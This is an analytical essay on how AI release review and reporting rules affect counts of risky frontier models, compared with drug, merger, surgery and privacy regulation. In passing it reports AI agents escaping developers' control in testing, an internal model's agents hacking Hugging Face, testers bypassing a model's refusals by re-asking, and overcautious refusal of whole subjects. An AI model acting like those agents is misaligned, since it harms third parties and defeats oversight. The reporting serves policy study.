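At least six jailbreaks of GPT-5.3-Codex have been published, while GPT-4.1 never had a system card in which any could be reported. Counting published jailbreaks therefore doesn't show which model was safer. Incident counts have the same problem. According to IBTimes UK, California's complaint states that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. As of July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed such failures. Other developers may have had fewer failures, looked for them less carefully, or chosen not to disclose them.

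The distortion can be large. Suppose developers release 20 models a year, 6 of them risky, and publish tests for half of the risky models and half of the safe ones. A reporting rule then makes them publish tests for all 20.

| Year | Models with published tests | Actually risky | Appear risky if silence counts as safe | Appear risky if silence counts as risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 10 | 6 | 3 | 13 |
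| After, with only disclosure improved | 20 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| After, with two risky models also made safe | 20 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If researchers count models without a report as safe, the number of risky releases appears to double after reporting becomes mandatory, even though the models are the same. It appears to rise by one even in the last row, where the rule made two models safe. If researchers count models without a report as risky, the number falls from 13 to 6 for the same models.

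Limiting the count to a developer that published before and after the rule removes this problem, but that developer's ratings can still change for reasons unrelated to the rule. OpenAI rated GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex below High in cybersecurity, then rated GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking High. A chart of these ratings would show risk jumping just as SB 53 took effect. The law did not affect the models' hacking ability, and part of the jump came from OpenAI's decision to be cautious when it could not rule out the higher level.

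An outside test gives a less dramatic picture. Irregular ran its challenges on GPT-5.3-Codex and on two of its predecessors, both rated below High.

| Irregular's challenges | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

GPT-5.2 Thinking did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex on all three, though the models used different software for the test, which could have affected their scores. In OpenAI's own simulated attacks, the newer model did clearly better, completing 80% of the scenarios compared with 47% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. A researcher who used OpenAI's rating would record a new level of danger in February 2026, while one who used Irregular's scores might record no change.

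## Where do models go when public release is restricted?

When the public can't use a model, its developer may still use it internally or offer it to selected customers, and another developer may release a similar model within months. All three happened in 2026. Taking any of these routes to escape a review or reporting rule would be substitution, but no public evidence shows a developer doing so.

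### Use inside the company

A developer that doesn't sell a model can still use it internally to write software or build its next model. This is worth money, but it doesn't by itself make withholding the model more attractive, because the developer could do the same with a model it also sells. It does favor withholding if a release would make the internal use less valuable, for example by letting competitors distil the model.

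The federal framework limits employees' access to a model under review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, points out that many earlier proposals overlooked internal use. The restriction covers some of that gap, but it may also give a company whose engineers rely on a new model another reason to submit it late or not at all.

A model can cause harm without ever being released to customers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the July attack on Hugging Face mainly to a research model that only OpenAI's own staff could use. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) called this model a prototype "never intended for public release" and said the company had deactivated it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the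 attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

The attack would not have changed a count of risky releases for July, because the model was internal. But nothing suggests that OpenAI kept it internal because of a rule, so the incident isn't a case of substitution.

Some proposals would regulate models before release. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must also address risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks it was a mistake that the law didn't cover the attack. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* describes an amendment OpenAI now supports, which would require developers to monitor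 frontier models for serious incidents during training or evaluation. This duty would apply even if the developer never planned to sell the model.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether companies now keep more models for internal use only. California receives summaries of the risks from internal use but doesn't publish them. OpenAI's public cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't answer the question either, because it concerned the model's launch in ChatGPT and Codex and wouldn't by itself stop employees from using it.

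### How soon do open models catch up?

If officials keep one developer's model off the market, people who want its capabilities can wait for someone else to publish the weights of a similar one. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones on its capabilities index by an average of four months. That gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

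The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyber skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the frontier. In 2025, AISI measured gaps of six to ten months. The newest estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, dated 16 October, uses a separate cyber index and a newer Chinese model.

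| Test | Open model | Performed like | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | Best available since January 2026 | Earlier closed models | 4 months on average |
| 70 short cyber tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| 70 short cyber tasks (AISI) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated attack on a company network (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
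| Cyber index (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The simulated attack requires a model to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert around 20 hours. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it used only a few such simulations.

The four-month gap Epoch estimated could be closer to eight months. Developers can train models towards public benchmarks, and *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis that also used private tests, suggests that public benchmarks underestimate the lag by almost a factor of two. According to the analysis, however, private testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models perform worse than they should.

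Open models that later match closed ones are also harder to control. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. A full run of the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Kimi K3, a later open model, helped with exploits without objection when British and American government testers jointly examined it, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

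### Does the lag measure the time a restriction buys?

Suppose a closed model is ready in January and an open model matches it in May. If a rule keeps the closed model from the public indefinitely, it appears to delay attackers' access to the capability by four months.

This assumes the open model would still arrive in May. If its developers had planned to train it on the closed model's answers, they would have to do without them and might need until August, in which case the restriction would gain seven months. Most leading closed models were on sale while Epoch and AISI measured the lags, so the measured lags reflect any help followers got from those models. A restriction could also speed up open models if customers who can't buy the closed model pay for an open one and so fund its development.

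Nobody has measured how much followers depend on released models. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trails so far behind on cyber exploits. If closed models refuse most requests for exploits, a model trained on their answers would see few examples. If this explanation is right, safeguards on hosted models may slow followers in the areas where their progress is most dangerous.

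The length of Anthropic's lead also depends on the date it is measured from. By Anthropic's account, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits about eight months after Anthropic first had a model that capable, but only six months after the first outside defenders received one.

A 30-day review delays the public release by at most 30 days, and an equivalent open model would normally still be months away when the review ended. Castro's objection that attackers can turn to open models from abroad is therefore much stronger against a permanent refusal than against a short review.

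The value of this lag depends on how defenders use it. AISI describes it as their chance to prepare before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. But security fixes can also help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### Weaker versions, smaller models and frequent updates

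Developers have begun to sell the public a more limited version of what they can build. Anthropic did this with Fable and Mythos. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had chosen a tiered release for GPT-5.4-Cyber. Google followed on 30 September by withholding Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

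There is little evidence that rules caused this. OpenAI's and Anthropic's April decisions came before the June executive order, and Google presented its decision as its own. The reporting laws also apply to the limited public versions, so a developer must still report a new frontier model to California even if it refuses most cyber requests. These releases look more like the case in the first table where developers add safeguards than the one where they switch to an equally risky model.

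Developers could avoid a rule more directly by staying below its compute threshold. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that they can structure their training to do so. Epoch's estimates show how much a threshold can miss.

| Model | Estimated training operations | Epoch index score | Above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | Yes |
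| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 | No |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | No |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 | Yes |

Kimi K2.5 scores nearly as high as GPT-5 and far higher than GPT-4, but it is the only one of the three below the European threshold for training compute. This isn't evidence that its developer, Moonshot, was avoiding the rule. Moonshot could have used about 1.7 times as much compute and stayed under the threshold, and DeepSeek could have used 2.4 times as much. A company training up to the limit would probably have come closer to it. Scarce computing power and efficient training are simpler explanations for why both companies stayed below it.

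A developer that updates its models often could also avoid review by calling each update too minor to count, and a 30-day review gives it a reason to try. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 on 9 June, Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Mythos 5.2 by 10 November. Reviewing every version would have taken up more than a third of the time between launches, unless the review overlapped with Anthropic's own testing. The closest thing to a known example of avoidance is Google's February upgrade of Gemini 3 Deep Think, which came without any safety discussion. No public evidence shows that Google labelled it an upgrade to avoid a report, and developers already updated their models often before these rules existed.

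### Does a secret framework favour large developers?

Only a few people have read the federal framework. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked President Trump to publish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that secrecy disadvantages smaller and open-source developers and could entrench the largest companies' models, but it offers no data. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its discussions, which supports part of the letter's premise.

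Companies that have seen the framework can prepare the secure storage and access logs that officials expect, while others may not know whether they can take part. Nolan reports that even businesses working with open weights are unsure whether they could submit a model, and that some fear customers will move to "government-approved" closed models. De Mooy expects companies to advertise that they have completed the review. There is little sign of such advertising so far, although Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted Astra.

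Being left out of the framework may also be an advantage. Nolan cites the view that companies trying to catch up will face fewer obstacles if it doesn't apply to their open models. Axios reported that many companies with less advanced systems would probably also fall outside it. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers whose releases the government is known to have interrupted, both attended the August briefing. Their familiarity with officials didn't prevent the interruptions, though both happened before the framework existed.

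Both effects could occur in different markets. A small developer might lose a contract with a bank that wants a reviewed model, but still gain ordinary customers while a larger rival waits for officials. Settling the question would require comparing sales or contracts before and after August, and no such comparison has appeared.

*Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, a newsletter essay from September, argues that mandatory audits and evaluators placed inside companies require legal and compliance teams that the largest developers can easily afford. A hypothetical fixed compliance cost of $10 million a year would take 0.05% of revenue at a company with $20 billion in sales, but 10% at one with $100 million.

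California avoids much of this problem by reserving its heavier duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. The European threshold and the NSA's test of cyber capability don't depend on revenue. Under rules like these, the most exposed entrant would be a well-funded company with a model near the frontier and few sales. Delay would also hurt that company more than a large developer, which can keep selling its previous model during a review, because a newcomer may have nothing else to sell.

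### When one review displaces another

One government's review can also interfere with another's. On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. However, AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

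Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. The companies launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* cites a US official as saying that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

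It is unclear how many models the request kept from AISI. Mythos 5.1 is the clearest case, and LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes AISI's lack of access to it to the American policy. The US official said the policy applied to every new frontier model, but The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access.

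The arrangement lasted a few weeks. On 12 October, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as a reversal by Washington. Asked whether the change would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

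AISI could still test the ordinary versions of Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna once they were on sale, but developers could no longer fix the problems it found before launch, which could be a substantial loss. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, and one of its scientists described companies strengthening their systems in response. Transformer found no comparable record for CAISI in the companies' system cards.

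The American testers may also have become less independent. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) said that officials at CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were informally reporting to a White House office. If a US review replaces a British one, just as many models are reviewed, but reviewers may find fewer of their flaws.

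Even if neither government excludes the other, a release takes longer when the tests run one after the other. A 30-day American review followed by the 20 business days of access that Europe's Code of Practice recommends for outside evaluators would take about 58 days. If both ran at the same time, they would take 30 days. A developer racing a competitor would have reason to skip whichever test was optional.

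## What did review and disclosure do in other industries?

Outside China, most of the AI rules are less than two years old, and nobody has yet measured their effect on risky releases. Researchers have had much longer to study similar rules in other industries. Drug regulators review new drugs and can refuse to approve them. Companies give officials advance notice of mergers, and the officials have a short time to review a deal but must go to court to stop it. Two American states began publishing death rates for heart surgery, which is similar to a reporting duty. Europe's privacy law imposed new costs on app developers without requiring them to get approval.

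### Did fewer new drugs mean fewer bad ones?

Until 1962, an American drug company had to show only that a new drug was safe, and the FDA had at most 180 days to object. Congress then required companies to prove that a drug worked, removed the time limit and let the FDA regulate clinical tests. Congress acted after thalidomide caused birth defects in Europe, although the FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law.

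Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted drugs that contained a single chemical formula never sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the new law, he fitted an equation to data from 1948 to 1962 that predicted the number of new drugs from the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. For 1963 to 1970, the equation predicted 41 new drugs a year, 25 more than companies introduced, and Peltzman attributed the whole gap to the law.

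Peltzman's equation is the weakest part of the argument. It estimates four coefficients from only 15 annual observations. The number of new drugs per year had also already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. The equation attributes that fall to changes in the market and predicts a recovery, but the recovery might never have come if companies were running out of promising research. Thalidomide could also have made companies and doctors more cautious regardless of the law.

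A comparison with Britain helps answer the first objection, because British companies had access to the same science. The United States introduced 13% more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61 but 48% fewer in 1966–71. Something specific to the United States therefore probably reduced the number of new drugs there, even if Peltzman's figure of 25 a year is too high. Later economists also used Britain as a control to separate the law's effect from other causes.

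Peltzman then asked whether the missing drugs were the bad ones. He used the American Medical Association's evaluations to classify a drug as doubtful if its effectiveness was unproven or if a cheaper drug seemed to work as well. He counted 16 doubtful drugs among 80 from 1960–62 and 9 among 94 from 1964–70. The table applies those shares to all the new drugs in each period, including those without an evaluation.

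| Period | New drugs a year | Doubtful share | Doubtful drugs a year | Other drugs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–62 | 37.0 | 20% | 7.4 | 29.6 |
| 1964–70 | 16.1 | 9.6% | 1.5 | 14.6 |

Companies introduced 5.9 fewer doubtful drugs a year. Splitting this change as in the 20-model example gives a volume effect of −3.1 and a composition effect of −2.8, so by this count the smaller number of drugs and the better mix contributed about equally. But companies also introduced 15 fewer other drugs a year, about two and a half times the drop in doubtful ones.

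Peltzman was less impressed by the change in the mix. He calculated that a difference this large had about a 7% chance of arising at random. Two states' lists of drugs for patients on public assistance didn't show the change either. California's list included 43% of the drugs introduced before the law and 29% of those introduced afterwards, and in Illinois the shares were similar. When he measured waste in money, it took up about the same fraction of consumers' gains from new drugs before and after the law. He concluded that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have done about as well as the FDA, and that the law cost consumers the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on their drug purchases.

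Peltzman attributes the small benefit to the market, which was already punishing bad drugs. The 16 doubtful drugs from before the law lost an average of about 13% of their market share each year, so companies had a reason not to develop more like them. Market pressure works less well against dangerous AI models, because most of the people the models could harm are not the developer's customers. Peltzman also left drug safety out of his main estimates and acknowledged that his method was inadequate for unusually harmful or beneficial drugs. His estimate of the net loss is therefore about ordinary quality, and we can't use it to judge whether review is worthwhile when the danger is a catastrophe.

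A count of approved drugs also omits the treatments many patients use before an approved drug is available. *Peltzman Revisited* argues that a full accounting must include those outside the FDA's jurisdiction, which may be unsafe and ineffective. Similarly, customers who can't get an AI model while it is under review might use an unreviewed open model instead.

### What deadlines do to reviewers

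Congress changed drug review again in 1992: companies began to pay fees that funded more reviewers, and in return the FDA accepted target dates for its decisions. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals then bunched in the weeks before the deadlines. They compared the later safety records of drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with those of drugs approved at other times.

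In the original results, drugs approved near the deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal by the company and 4.4 times the odds of a later "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Very few drugs are ever withdrawn, so the withdrawal estimate was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

FDA staff then wrote to the journal, disputing the result and saying that the data contained errors. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected the data and replied that drugs approved near the deadline still had more problems. The original ratios are therefore unreliable measures of the size of the difference. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) again linked approvals just before a deadline with more withdrawals and safety warnings, so the direction of the difference has better support.

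The deadline may not be the cause. Reviewers may spend longest on the drugs they find hardest to judge, and those drugs would cause more problems later whatever the deadline. The 2012 paper offers some evidence against this explanation, because records of the FDA's advisory committees suggest that deadlines cut short the last stage of deliberation.

For AI, the finding is most relevant to the American AI Security Act. A drug doesn't go on sale just because the FDA misses a target date, but the bill would let a developer release its model if the NSA missed its deadline, so the NSA would be under more pressure to finish on time. If the pattern in drugs carries over, researchers should record how close to the deadline each review ended, because approvals made just before the deadline may include more mistakes.

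### When mergers no longer needed notice

American companies that plan a merger above a certain size must notify the federal antitrust agencies and wait 10 to 30 days before completing it. Congress introduced this rule in 1976 because companies had been merging quickly and quietly, knowing that courts would find it hard to separate them afterwards. The government's case against one gas company lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times, according to Stapp (2019) in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*.

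In 2001, Congress raised the threshold for reporting mergers from roughly $10–15 million to $50 million. Mergers that harmed competition were still illegal at any size, but companies no longer had to notify the government of smaller mergers in advance. In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) used this change to study the effects of advance notice.

He compared the newly exempt deals with larger deals that still needed notice. Within each group, he also compared mergers between companies in the same industry with other mergers. The second comparison is useful because a booming economy or a saving on paperwork should encourage both kinds of merger, while escaping antitrust scrutiny should mainly encourage mergers between competitors.

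Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply among those deals alone. Wollmann's (2018) *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* estimates 324 extra mergers between competitors a year, involving acquired companies with revenue of roughly $50 billion over ten years. The result barely changed when he left out software companies or deals above $150 million.

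Before the change, the agencies blocked only about 13 mergers of any size each year. Once the notice requirement was gone, companies made about 25 extra mergers for every one the agencies used to block. Counting only blocked mergers would therefore miss nearly all of the rule's effect, as deterrence theory predicts.

Companies also disclosed less about the deals that no longer needed notice. Wollmann found in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* that about 60% of American deals between 1994 and 2011 had no public price. By the end of that period, unpriced deals had risen by nearly 50% relative to priced ones. He inferred some of the missing prices from buyers' annual accounts, and most of those were between about $10 million and $100 million. Including the unpriced deals raised his estimate of the revenue in exempt mergers between competitors from $273 billion to $658 billion.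 An exemption for smaller AI models could similarly leave researchers with the worst records on the models that developers moved outside the rule.

Some companies seem to have adjusted the price of a deal to stay under the threshold, although the law forbids this. In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, Kepler, Naiker and Stewart found 28% to 45% more deals than expected just below it. This kind of evidence needs care because prices can also cluster when people choose round numbers. Wollmann's data contain 293 deals at exactly $50 million and only a handful at prices slightly above or below. A cluster of AI models just under a compute threshold would be a comparable warning sign.

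Stapp accepts that the rule changed the number of mergers but objects that Wollmann did not show harm. The industry codes in the data are far broader than real markets, so two funeral homes a thousand miles apart count as competitors. Some of the extra mergers may also have been good ones that companies had avoided for fear of a mistaken investigation. Wollmann acknowledged that he could not weigh the social costs against the benefits.

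His later work on kidney dialysis partly answers the objection, because patients need a clinic nearby, which makes the real markets easier to identify. According to Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*, exempt dialysis mergers almost completely escaped enforcement and made care worse, while the agencies policed reported mergers effectively. Requiring notice of every dialysis merger from 1996 to 2017 would have brought benefits of about $2 billion and cost $10 million.

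Of the five cases, this one is closest to the American system of 30-day reviews without a general power to refuse. It suggests that a short notice period can change what companies attempt. But the antitrust agencies had a clear legal standard and could ask a court to stop a deal. Without similar powers, officials who learned that a model was dangerous would have to rely on persuasion or improvised measures such as export controls.

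### Which patients received surgery?

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for coronary bypass surgery by hospital and by surgeon. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can see risks that the adjustment misses. A surgeon can therefore improve their score either by operating more skilfully or by avoiding the riskiest patients.

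*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 to compare these two states with the rest of the country. It covered patients who had bypass surgery and everyone admitted to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not a surgeon operated. The larger group matters because surgeons can't change who is in it by choosing whom to operate on.

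After publication began, bypass patients in the two states were healthier than before, relative to patients elsewhere. Surgeons performed more operations overall, and the increase was among healthier patients. Sicker patients benefited from being more likely to reach hospitals suited to difficult cases. On balance, though, spending on heart patients rose and their health outcomes worsened, particularly for the sickest.

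*The Effects of New York's Bypass Surgery Provider Profiling* (Peterson, DeLong and colleagues, 1998) reached a more favourable conclusion. It found that deaths after bypass surgery among older patients fell by 33% in New York between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally, with no sign that patients had lost access to surgery. But the death rate among patients who had the operation would also fall if surgeons avoided the sickest, so the results for all heart attack patients are more informative. Dranove and his co-authors limited their conclusion to the short run, because their data cover only the first few years and surgeons may have improved later.

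An AI developer could improve its published results in much the same two ways, by building better safeguards or by refusing whole subjects, which would turn away legitimate biologists along with dangerous users. The published tests alone would show the same improvement in either case. To tell the two apart, a researcher would also need to know how many harmless requests the model refused and where the people who made them went instead.

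### Apps that left and apps that never appeared

The GDPR, which has also delayed some AI models, began to apply in May 2018. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law caused about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect.

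Most of the apps that left had few users, so the public lost little when they disappeared. The fall in new apps was more serious. Developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed, so if they make half as many, the missing apps will include some that would have become popular. In the researchers' model of the market, the law reduces total app use, and consumers' gains from apps, by about a third in the long run.

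The comparison has no clean control group because the law covered any app offered to Europeans, wherever its developer was based. The researchers therefore relied heavily on the timing of the changes and on their model. Google could also have removed neglected apps for its own reasons around the same time. The researchers judged an app's quality by how much people used it, which is a poor measure of how it treated their data. If many of the missing apps would have misused personal information, part of the apparent loss was the protection the law was meant to provide.

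Frontier AI has far fewer entrants, but the distinction between exit and entry still applies. When a developer retires an old model that few people use, the public can see this and hardly anyone is worse off. If a rule leads a developer never to train a model, the loss could be large, or it could be exactly what the rule's supporters wanted.

### Volume, composition and harm

| Study | Rule | Volume | Composition | Harm |
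|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peltzman | Companies must prove that new drugs work | New drugs fell by 61% | Doubtful share fell from 20% to 10% by one measure; no improvement on two state lists | Estimated net loss to buyers; main estimates exclude safety |
| Carpenter and colleagues | Deadlines for drug reviewers | Approvals bunched before deadlines | More later problems among drugs approved near a deadline | More withdrawals and warnings for those drugs; size disputed |
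| Wollmann | Smaller mergers no longer need notice | 324 more mergers between competitors a year | Shift towards mergers between competitors | Not measured in 2019; worse dialysis care in later work |
| Dranove and colleagues | Publication of surgical death rates | More operations | Healthier patients | Worse outcomes for the sickest, in the short run |
| Janßen and colleagues | Privacy duties for apps | A third of apps left; new apps fell by half | Exits mostly little-used apps; lost entry included likely successes | Less app use; privacy gains not measured |

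The number of operations or products was a poor guide to harm. The heart surgery rule increased the number of operations while outcomes worsened for the sickest patients, and many of the apps that disappeared were ones nobody missed. The mix of patients or products was more informative, but only because the researchers had an outside measure of it, such as the Medical Association's ratings or a patient's medical history. Outside tests such as Irregular's could serve the same purpose for AI models.

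Wollmann's 2019 study has the most convincing evidence that a rule changed behaviour, because its comparison groups rule out many other causes, but it has only weak evidence about harm. The studies of deadlines and surgery followed what happened to patients, but neither tested whether review or disclosure in general is better than no rule. The deadline study tested a timetable within an existing review system, and the surgery study tested a particular way of publishing results.

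### Why AI is harder to study

Wollmann studied more than 57,000 mergers, and Janßen's group studied millions of apps. GovAI's dataset covers only 375 AI releases, all from four companies. If one company changes its strategy in the year a rule begins, the result may look like an effect of the rule. With so few releases, random variation may look like one too. If developers averaged five risky releases a year, each independent of the others, about one year in four would have three or fewer without any rule.

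Because there are so few developers, a rule has to change the decisions of a few large companies rather than discourage thousands of small entrants, as it did for apps. Each of these companies can negotiate with officials and help shape the rule. But officials could examine every frontier model individually, which no one could do with every app.

Frequent updates make it harder to link later harm to a model. A drug keeps the same formula, so Peltzman could compare its sales in the first and fourth years, and Carpenter's group could wait for safety problems to emerge. Anthropic released two successors to Mythos 5 within about five months. By the time investigators trace an attack to a model, its developer may have changed the safeguards several times or replaced the model. But updates also let the developer of a hosted model repair a fault for every user at once, which a drug maker can't do.

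Open weights remove that advantage and weaken the lessons from the other industries. Companies can withdraw a harmful drug, and Google can take an app out of its store. Peltzman's argument that experience corrects mistakes depends on this, because buyers who learned that a drug was useless could stop buying it. With open weights, an attacker can keep using a dangerous model after everyone else has stopped.

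Merger review is the closest parallel. Congress required advance notice of mergers because courts can undo them only slowly and at great expense. By the same reasoning, the case for advance review is strongest for open-weight models, yet the federal AI framework leaves them out.

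## What comparison would separate fewer releases from different ones?

Peltzman could count new drugs and Wollmann could count mergers because other people already kept lists of them. Nobody keeps a complete list of frontier models. Researchers can list the released ones, but they can't tell from that list whether a rule stopped the release of a risky model or nobody had built one.

### A register that includes unreleased models

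A more useful register would list every model that reaches a stated level on a fixed outside test, such as solving 50 of Irregular's 226 cyber challenges, whether or not the developer releases it. With that threshold, the register would include GPT-6 Astra but not GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers would also have to examine models that developers had shelved, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, and models that companies use only for their own research.

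Each entry would need to show when the developer finished the model, began using it internally and submitted it for review, when the reviewers made their decision, and when outsiders first got access. Suppose a model reaches users 90 days after completion and reviewers have it for 30 of those days. Review then accounts for at most 30 days of the wait, plus any time the developer spent preparing its submission. The entry would also give the model's risk before and after safeguards, and every change that reviewers required.

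| Item | Public | Governments hold some of it | Only developers hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Occasional remarks by executives | Dates for models they have tested | Dates for all other models |
| Internal use | Brief mentions in system cards | Risk summaries sent to California | When use began, by whom and for what |
| Submission and decision | China's accepted filings; a few company statements | Applications, refusals and dates | Models they chose not to submit |
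| Release | Dates and terms of public launches | Names of some approved customers | Planned dates; undisclosed private releases |
| Risk before safeguards | System cards and some outside tests | CAISI's tests; European Model Reports | Unpublished tests, especially of shelved models |
| Risk after safeguards | The same, usually with less detail | The same | Records of misuse and of blocked requests |
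| Changes required by review | Vague statements, such as "many changes" to GPT-5.6 | Reviewers' requests | Whether they had already planned the change |

An outside tester can fill in much of an entry for an open model. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the Chinese model's release date, 16 June, and compares its cyber capabilities to those of Claude Opus 4.6. The model's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American comparison models. Because the weights are open, the model is about as risky with safeguards as without them. The assessment can't supply the internal history, such as when Z.ai finished the model or whether its staff used it before release.

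### Has CAISI started publishing again?

The US government could fill many of the gaps for American models. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards, so CAISI should have good data on how capable the models were before safeguards were applied.

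The following month, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government implemented the June executive order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* attributes this to people familiar with the matter and reports that CAISI kept testing models internally.

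Publication has resumed only in part. CAISI released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese open-weight model, followed six days later. No assessment devoted to an American model appears to have followed. On 8 November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research. In late November, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page listed only the GLM-5.2 assessment as news, but the page may be incomplete, since it omits the Kimi K3 assessment.

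The exception for Chinese models may reflect an older instruction. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), the administration's AI Action Plan directs the centre to publish evaluations of frontier models from China. American models appear in these reports as comparisons, sometimes anonymously. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, notes that the Kimi K3 assessment gives an average score of 76.2% for leading American models without naming them, so a researcher can't assign that score to any particular release. The Decoder adds that the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the score doesn't measure risk with safeguards on.

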